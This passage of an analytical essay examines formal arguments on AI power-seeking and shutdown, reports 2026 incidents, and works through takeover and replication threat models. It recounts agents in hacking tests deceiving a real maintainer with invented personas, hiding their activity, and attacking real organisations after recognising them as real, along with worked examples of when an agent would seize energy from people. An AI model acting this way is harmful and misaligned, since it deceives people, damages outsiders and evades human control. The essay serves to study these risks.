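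A defender of the original prediction can still argue that people usually want machines to do things in the outside world. The chess robot wins no more games while counting sheep in Dreamland than it does when switched off, so it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason it avoids shutdown. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent's goal concerns the outside world, and the theorems were meant to hold without assumptions of that kind.

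### Whether permutations predict behaviour

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines an agent on Turner and colleagues' map that gives shutdown a value of 3, each of the two spots on the left 2, each of the two spots on the right 1, and the starting point and two entrances 0. This agent will switch itself off. Only one in eight permutations of its values assign the 3 to shutdown, but that doesn't change what this agent does.

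The many permutations that favour staying on could matter if they showed that an agent that accepts shutdown might easily have ended up with one of them after slightly different training. Thorstad argues that they don't show this, using himself as an example. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

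Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady, with a value of −150, or murder her, with a value of −500. Some crime is then his best option in 18 of the 24 permutations of the four values. Adding blackmail and murder has raised that share from a half to three quarters, but it has hardly made him more likely to become a criminal. Thorstad expects a superintelligent machine to be similar. He thinks that even with imperfect training, it could reliably learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

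This objection shows that a share of permutations isn't a probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's example is less convincing as evidence that training will go well. He had parents, a conscience and years of practice at living with other people, and it is disputed whether training can do the same for a machine. The permutation that turns him into a robber would have shown up early in his childhood. But training can't remove a wrong goal that earns as much reward as the right one, as happened with the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests. To predict what a trained agent will do, we would need to know which goals fit its training equally well.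 There will be far fewer of these goals than there are permutations, and there is no guarantee that most of them favour shutdown or that most oppose it.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a machine's goals are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He lets her care about everything that happens, including which action she takes. If Sia loves calculating pi, she might dislike stopping to seize a power station, even if doing so would help her calculate more digits later.

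He proves that when Sia faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. For example, if no further choices follow, she is as likely to prefer seizing the power station as leaving it alone. He finds three biases when there are more than two options or when one choice leads to others.

Sia is biased towards *leaving less to chance*. If an action would lead to each possible world *W* with probability P(W), Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

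‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

This is 1 for an action with a certain result, about 0.71 for a fifty-fifty gamble, and 0.5 for an action with four equally likely results. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random values, so it tends to be middling. The value of a certain result is more often very high or very low, and Sia chooses the option that scores highest. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three options about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, favoring those that leave less to chance. The bias is fairly small and has no obvious connection with acquiring resources. Gallow suggests that it might even discourage Sia from making herself more intelligent, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

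Sia is also biased towards *keeping her desires*. Suppose she can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a single third outcome. If the three have independent random values, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow doesn't claim that this holds for every decision, but he expects the same mechanism to work in many. He accepts that it might make Sia unwilling to let people shut her down to change her desires.

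Finally, Sia is biased towards having more choices later. In one example, a game offers her five prizes, one per day, and ends when she takes one, which she must eventually do. The first day's prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five.

Gallow shows that this can differ from a bias towards survival, although it sounds very much like one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one of her possible plans is to take the safe option immediately, while all the others start with a round of roulette. Gallow finds that, other things being equal, a random Sia who chooses a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option immediately.

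He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. He also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. It also isn't clear that getting rid of people would give Sia more choices, since dealing with other agents forces her to make many decisions.

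Gallow's result is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown. On Turner and colleagues' map, shutdown ends the agent's choices and staying on gives it more, whereas in the roulette game the safe option ends its choices. Real off switches are more like the map, because a switched-off machine can't choose anything and a running one usually can. The roulette game is a good reason not to treat survival as a universal goal, but it gives little reassurance about ordinary shutdown.

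Gallow's argument about resources is stronger. Like Sharadin, he points out that wealth can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of pursuing it. A defender might reply that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of Sia's desires that nobody has.

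### Tarsney's definitions of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is true in the idea without relying on a particular model of rewards. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random, with no outcome given special treatment and no pattern of values ruled out in advance, except that the agent can't be indifferent between all the outcomes.

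At any point in the tree, an agent can bring about certain *lotteries* (probability distributions over the final outcomes), and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them. Tarsney compares these ranges in four ways, which give different degrees of instrumental convergence. Convergence is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, *strict* if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolute* if it is certain to.

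| Comparison | What the wider range does | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Contains the whole narrower range and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | Extends beyond the narrower range in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Contains a relabelled copy of the narrower range and something more | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | Extends in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the narrower range | Strict |

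An agent that can choose among A, B and C has more power by *inclusion* than one that can choose only between A and B. If the agent likes C best, it prefers the larger set. Otherwise it has no preference between the sets and picks one at random with equal probability. If the three options have independent random values, the agent picks the larger set two times in three.

*Interiority* requires more. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 60% likely, and the other two 20% each. With more money or computing power, it could make its chosen outcome 80% likely and the others 10% each. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another will want the better odds, and will accept a small enough risk to get them.

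The *permuted* comparisons measure how much influence the agent has, but not which outcomes it can influence. This weakens the prediction, though it seems sensible if we don't know what the agent wants. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives the agent a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of A and B, going down offers the same lottery as going up, plus an extra one. But C has the same probability in every lottery, and both lotteries below make B more likely than going up does. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers A to B, and down if it prefers B to A. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either, so the extra option doesn't make it more likely to go down.

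Under *permuted interiority*, more agents do choose the wider range. Suppose one position gives A a probability of 80% and B and C 10% each, and leaves the agent no further choice. Another lets the agent choose any lottery that gives B a probability of at least 50%. Swapping A and B in the fixed lottery puts it well inside the wider range. More than half of random agents would choose the wider range, although an agent that cares almost exclusively about A would still take the fixed lottery.

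Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that follows if it does nothing. A surviving agent could presumably get roughly the same lottery by sitting still, and it has other options too. Tarsney admits that this involves some idealisation, since people may treat an idle machine differently from one they have switched off, in which case the surviving agent couldn't get the same lottery by sitting still. The argument about resources needs even more idealisation, because it holds only if money or computing power helps with every possible goal.

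### When options cannot be ranked

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's range of possibilities contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict, even in his weak sense, what random agents will choose.

In the four-outcome case of his proof, the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utilities for two kinds of agent.

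| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. We need to know which kind of agent we are dealing with, but not which outcomes it considers good or bad. Random goals can be mostly of one kind or mostly of the other without favouring any particular outcome, so we can't tell which option has more power if we know nothing about the agent's goals.

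The problem becomes smaller as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than this by its own standards, whether it is easy to please and wants to avoid the bad outcome or hard to please and wants the good one. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about a machine that has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, unless the machine would have to sacrifice a lot to try or can expect a very good outcome without it.

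It predicts much less about a machine in a world like today's, where many people, companies and governments limit one another's power. Seeking power there is risky and can rule out other things an agent may want, such as a quiet life.

Even absolute power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They would all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would accept anything anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person's power to decide depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop them. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

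### Random goals and trained goals

All these results depend on a list of possible outcomes that someone has drawn up, and Dreamland shows how much can depend on that list. Apart from Turner and Tadepalli's extension, they also describe agents that always choose what best serves their goals. Applying the results to real machines requires the most important assumption, that goals produced by training resemble randomly drawn goals, at least in how they treat shutdown and power.

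None of the theorems supports this assumption. Gallow grants the assumption but thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other desires it could have. Tarsney says that he has given no argument for regarding the goals of real machines as close to random, and that such machines might predictably be uninterested in power. He thinks the results would matter if most possible goals favoured seeking power and developers couldn't be confident that they had trained the tendency out. None of these models represents training, so they can't show whether developers can do this.

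The results are sensitive to training, because a moderate, consistent effect on agents' values can outweigh an enormous number of alternatives. If the values of the four outcomes are again random numbers between 0 and 1, but training adds 0.5 to the value of shutdown, then shutdown is best for about 73% of agents instead of 25%. With a thousand alternatives instead of three, shutdown would be best for only about one agent in a thousand without the bonus, but for slightly more than half with it.

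Training could instead lower the value an agent places on shutdown. If it subtracts 0.5 from that value, shutdown is best for fewer than 2% of agents, even with only three alternatives. If developers reward an agent only for finishing tasks, which it can't do while switched off, they may unintentionally teach it to value shutdown less than a random agent would.

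## What an agent without a body can do

However an agent comes by its goal, it can harm people only if it can affect them. Software can do this without a body by giving instructions that people or other machines carry out, once someone connects it to a browser, an email account or a payment card. Powerful people usually do harm this way too. A bank manager forecloses on a house by signing a letter, and a general orders soldiers to fire the guns.

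Until recently, writers could only guess how much an agent could do without a body. In 2026, language-model agents affected strangers through other computers, money, conversation and paid work, though some of these routes worked better than others.

### Other computers

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, set agents a hacking exercise on simulated computer networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs took 19 actions that the exercise didn't call for against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, took 17 of the 19. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

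In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left behind accounts that later agents found and used. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but the institute writes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

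The agents deceived the maintainer to finish the exercise, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Scientific American reports that the institute considers this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. However, errors in the set-up led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond it. Some agents that had everything they needed also went beyond it, so the errors aren't the whole explanation. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it doesn't yet know to what extent they thought the maintainer was part of a fictional scenario. The runs are therefore better evidence of what agents can reach than of how often they would behave like this in ordinary work.

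Two days after the alert in London, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in its own tests. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking exercises after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected.

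The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In each run, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise. The model considered that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea.
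- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is a fair description of the Mythos 5 case, but less so of Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised its mistake. Opus 4.7 bore no ill will towards the company whose database it opened, but that did not lessen the harm. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic says the models used only basic techniques, so an agent may not need extraordinary intelligence to do this kind of damage.

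### Money

During its run, Mythos 5 also tried several ways of getting money to buy something it needed, but they all failed. People give other agents money to spend. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit and spend less than $100,000. SFist (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

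Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the café's lead agent hired a barista by advertising the job, reading applications, interviewing candidates by phone and making an offer. Swedish labour inspectors visited the café and passed it.

Neither agent has had much business success. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, says that the café spent about $38,000 early on and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then moved Mona to a different language model, which cut back on orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona had bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using an oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's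 AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers that is losing money fast. An agent that can't run a café profitably is unlikely to gain control of the world's resources, at least by trading.

A bad manager still affects the people who work for it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many human managers would have done the same, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. In Stockholm, Mona messaged baristas in the middle of the night. Ynet describes an experiment in which software times how long each barista takes to make a coffee and counts wasted movements. A machine can do all of this without wanting power over anyone. Andon Labs limits the damage by employing the workers itself and guaranteeing their pay, but another company could choose not to.

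### Persuasion

An agent without a body can ask people to do things it can't, such as opening an account or a door. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a machine that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The table gives the average shift, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

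| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising for another eight hours with the AI that had beaten them, they were still about four points behind.

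The AI seems to have won simply by writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. This gives some support to Pinker's complaint that people imagine intelligence as a magic potion. But unlike a human debater, an agent can produce that volume in thousands of conversations at once.

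In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared. This is some comfort to anyone worried about machines changing what a population believes, but less so if the agent only needs someone to approve a payment, because that person has to stay persuaded for only a minute.

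The participants were also paid to take part and risked at most £1. In the AISI incident, the agent failed to persuade the maintainer, who had reason to be suspicious because checking proposed code is part of a maintainer's job. People who expect to be deceived and have time to check are probably much harder to persuade than the experiment suggests.

### Hired hands

Agents can also pay people to do what the agents can't. RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, lets software post jobs for people and pay them. Semafor found more than 11,000 advertisements there, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver more beer when it was running low. The legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving a car or meeting someone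 face to face.

How often this happens is much less clear. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. Of these, 99 had come through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so the researchers can't prove that an AI acted alone in any of these cases. Requesters had marked only 37 jobs as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker positions filled. These figures are weak evidence that software already directs a physical workforce.

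The 303 jobs attracted 50,953 applications, although the median payment was only $25 per worker, so a lack of willing people is not the obstacle. Applicants could not easily find out who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the jobs, including all 99 that came through software channels.

Workers can limit what an agent gets done by refusing a job that seems wrong, asking questions or calling the police, but only if they can see what the job is for. Someone who photographs a building or collects a parcel may have no idea. Criminal gangs have long divided up work this way, and an agent could do it without any person knowing the whole plan. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on the listings. The rules flagged 52 as suspicious, only one of them wrongly, so the site could have caught many of the worst jobs with little effort.

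### What the agent needs from people

All of these channels depend on equipment that people keep running. An agent runs on chips in a data centre that needs electricity, cooling and technicians to replace failed parts. Specialised factories make the chips, using materials and machinery from many countries. If people everywhere stopped working, the power would eventually fail and the agent would stop too. The Stockholm café also depends on people, on a smaller scale. One of its workers said Mona would have found it very hard to cope without someone there to fix problems.

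There is some reason to think a rational agent would look after people out of self-interest. Killing everyone would be a serious mistake by its own standards, because it would lose the technicians it relies on. Technicians need food, housing and doctors, and their successors need schools, so an agent that planned to run for decades would have reason to preserve a good deal of ordinary life.

But the agent needs people's work, and people can work while living badly. Nineteenth-century mine owners depended completely on miners, yet many made them work long hours in dangerous conditions and gave them little say in their lives. The argument also doesn't apply to people whose work the agent doesn't need, such as the retired and the severely ill.

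The agent's dependence on people doesn't automatically give them power over it. It needs technicians, but rarely a particular one. The data centre pays technicians to replace failed disks, and they usually don't know which programs run on the servers. An agent that pays its bills gets electricity on the same terms as everyone else. People could use its dependence against it only if they knew what it was doing and enough of them acted together.

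Goals with a limited payoff usually give an agent less reason to accumulate resources, but a short deadline also removes its reason to care about the people who maintain its hardware. An agent that must finish a task by Friday needs the power to stay on until then, but gains nothing from having healthy engineers next year.

Whether an agent with a long-term goal would seize control depends on whether machines can take over the work of maintaining its hardware. Suppose the agent values each year it keeps running at 1. If it leaves people alone, there is a 2% chance each year that they switch it off, so it can expect to run for about 50 years. If it seizes control and people stop maintaining its hardware, it lasts only three years, so it chooses to leave people alone.

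Now suppose that robots can run the power stations and make the chips. Seizing control has a 70% chance of giving the agent 100 years and a 30% chance of getting it destroyed at once, which averages 70 years. The agent now prefers to seize control, although its goal and its attitude to people have not changed. If the chance of success were only 40%, it would still leave people alone.

In this example, the agent keeps people fit for work until it can replace them, and after that it has no reason of its own to keep them well. It would also have reason to speed up robot development, which nobody would find suspicious because many companies want robots too. Still, the time while the agent depends on people is valuable to them, because they can use it to decide which work to hand over and which to keep.

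### Robots and copies

Machines can't yet do all of this work. Andon Labs, which wants to automate every part of an organisation, still hires people to make coffee. According to Lichtenberg, its co-founder Lukas Petersson joked at a business conference that the company hadn't yet found a coffee maker that software could operate directly. He thinks AI could already replace people entirely in a vending-machine business, and could do the same at a company like Walmart in about two years and in health care in five. These are rough guesses from someone who sells the technology. Repairing a power line after a storm is at least as unpredictable as serving in a café, and an agent that orders eggs for a kitchen without a stove needs a better understanding of the physical world as well as the ability to move an arm.

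But companies are working on the problem. Anthropic has opened a preview of a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator lists data collection for robotics companies among the site's uses, so some of the people it hires may be helping train machines that could do their jobs.

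Software can spread to new computers much more easily than it can build them. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, covers four abilities an agent would need to replicate without help: getting resources, copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) off the developer's computers, running copies on other computers, and keeping them there. In 2025, *RepliBench* found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating this way, though they completed many of the component tasks.

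In May, Euronews (2026) reported what it called the first known demonstration of AI replicating autonomously. Palisade Research, an American group, had told agents to break into vulnerable computers in an isolated test environment and set up working copies there. The Decoder reported a success rate of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5% for Opus 4 a year earlier. But the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a freely available model. The test therefore did not show whether they could steal their own weights from the companies that run them. It also provided little evidence about whether agents would try to replicate without being told to. Outside experts told Live Science that they worry more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting on their own.

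Copies would make an agent harder to switch off, because people would have to find all of them. The agent would still depend on people to build and power the computers it ran on. If a hundred copies ran in a hundred buildings, the agent could survive a raid on any one building, but not a long power failure across all of them.

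## When acquiring resources would lower human quality of life

An agent can acquire resources without hurting anyone. If it rents idle servers at the market price, their owner gains as well. People are worse off only if the agent takes something they need or acquires resources in a way that harms them.

### Wanting money and robbing banks

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims about things like power, each stronger than the one before:

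1. *Goal Realization*: power would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, and partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

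A purely instrumentally rational agent can't reason its way to these scruples, but it could have something similar. Its utility function might count harm to other people as a loss. It would then leave the bank alone even if it was certain to escape.

How well such a scruple protects people depends on its size. Suppose an agent running a bottling plant gains one point for each crate of water it sells and loses 1,000 points if it drains a nearby village's wells. It leaves the wells alone if they hold enough water for 800 crates, but drains them if they hold enough for 5,000. Thorstad calls the large-scale version of this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives that badness far too little weight in the first place.

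Thorstad accepts that training will leave machines with some goals people don't want. Even a machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. But he objects that nobody has shown that the errors will be large enough to produce either of these outcomes. This is a good objection to predictions of catastrophe, but a much smaller error can leave the villagers without their wells. The agent drains them without any goal of ruling humanity, because somebody set its penalty without knowing how much water there was.

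### A world divided into regions

Some people expect a machine that doesn't care about humans to ignore them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test this idea. They divide the universe into *n* regions, one of which contains all the people. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it holds limit which actions it can take. Actions can use up resources or produce more of them. The agent judges its whole plan by the state in which each region ends up:

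U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every possible state of that region adds the same amount to this total. It then has no reason to protect or damage the region, and acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan that replaces whatever resources it uses. For example, building solar panels takes energy, but the panels eventually collect more energy than it took to build them. They prove that if such a plan is available in the human region, and what it produces would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the region, then every optimal strategy includes getting resources from the human region.

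An agent that cares a little about the human region will still extract resources from it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Suppose the agent can score 100 points elsewhere without using the human region, or 140 with energy from it. Suppose too that the difference between the best and worst states of the human region is worth 30 points to the agent. The agent will extract resources there, because it gains 40 points elsewhere and can lose at most 30 in the region. If the difference were worth 50 points, the theorem would no longer apply, and the agent might leave the region alone.

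These theorems don't show that people would suffer unless we also assume that the agent and the people need the same things. An agent "gets resources from a region" if it does anything there that produces resources for it, which could mean putting panels on an empty roof or buying electricity at a fair price.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this assumption in an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions that each contain a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can gain one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, which then becomes an X forever. It can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

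Suppose the human region contains 0101, the arrangement people prefer, and the only other region contains 0000. An agent indifferent to the human region burns all four positions there and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. This scores 4, compared with 2 if it had left the human region alone.

An agent that cares equally about both regions also interferes with people. It can score 4 without touching their region, but 5 by burning three of the six 0s and changing the other three to 1s. That leaves no 0s anywhere, which destroys the pattern people liked. The agent does this because it values the human region for the number of 1s in it, not for the pattern people wanted.

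The result also requires the agent to find and carry out the best possible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit no real system could do in a realistic environment. Extra resources must never make the agent worse off, although in practice someone has to store and guard them. The agent must also be outside the world it acts on, so that people can't easily destroy it and their resistance is only another predictable effect of its actions. Finally, it must still have a use for more resources after it has exploited the other regions, which an agent with a bounded goal may not.

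The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that Earth's resources would still have value even if there were plenty elsewhere. A machine could build solar panels both in the asteroid belt and on Earth, and it would leave Earth alone only if using it took more resources than it yielded. They estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and that living things store around 10<sup>8</sup> joules per square metre. Burning all the living things on a piece of land would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. A machine seeking energy would have much more reason to cover farmland with panels than to burn the crops.

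### What people could offer in exchange

People rarely take what they want by force, because buying it is usually easier. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who expect intelligent machines to behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. The obvious worry is that a machine that does everything better than people would have no reason to trade with them.

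Economists answer this worry with the idea of *comparative advantage*. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example. Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her even though Alice is faster.

A machine could hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. Any computing time it uses to control repair robots is time it can't use to find primes. It may therefore hire human technicians instead and offer them, say, the formula for a vaccine in return.

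Hiring people to do repairs benefits the machine only if they don't use much of whatever it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so a machine short of chips can gain by hiring them. But they do need energy, and a machine short of energy would use less by doing the repairs itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a machine would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

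Even when the machine benefits from hiring people, they may not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines how to divide tasks to produce the most, not what anyone earns. Suppose a machine can repair a server with computing time worth $4 to it. It will pay a person at most $4 for the job. If the person can do one repair a day and needs $10 a day for food and rent, the trade is efficient but the worker can't survive on it. The machine could also make food more expensive by buying up farmland for solar panels.

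Horses are the usual warning, because there are far fewer of them now than before cars and tractors. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, another essay on the Forum, gives three reasons to doubt that people will share their fate. People differ enough from AIs to specialise in other work, they can use new technology to become more productive, and they own the wealth that automation creates. These differences are real, since horses can't retrain or own property. But the essay doesn't claim that higher wages are guaranteed, and shares help only the people who own them, for as long as the machine respects their ownership.

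### When taking beats trading

Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps what it has. In the example, Alice can hire Betty or do her own taxes, but she can't take Betty's house. A sufficiently powerful machine might be able to take what people own instead of trading for it.

Suppose people use one unit of energy a year and do work worth 3 to an agent. If the agent took that energy, it could produce something worth 10, which is 7 more than it gets from trading. It will therefore take the energy unless it would lose more than 7 in the conflict. If it would lose 9, taking the energy is worth 1, less than the 3 from trading, so it keeps trading. If it would lose 4, taking it is worth 6, so it takes the energy.

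People become safer if their work becomes more valuable to the agent. If their work were worth 8, the prospect of losing more than 2 in a conflict would deter the agent. But if the agent became more efficient and could make 20 from the same energy, only the prospect of losing more than 12 would deter it, even if their work were still worth 8.

The agent's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks, because it fights once but gains 7 every year afterwards. If it loses 50 in the conflict, it needs just over seven years to recover the loss. It will therefore keep trading if it cares only about the next five years, but fight if it cares about the next fifty.

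### The case for giving machines legal rights

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make trade the better choice. They start with current law, under which a company owns its AI and can switch it off or reprogram it if the AI's goals differ from the company's. People and the AI can each try to defeat the other or leave it alone. The table gives their invented payoffs, with people's first and the AI's second.

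| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

In this *prisoner's dilemma*, people and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

People could promise not to switch the AI off, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that this would be enough. People would give something up by keeping such a promise, so the AI has reason to expect them to break it. A deal may also be impossible. People would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Exploiting an AI that doesn't fight back must therefore be worth more than 4,000, so a deal is possible when it is worth 5,000 but not when it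 is worth 3,999.

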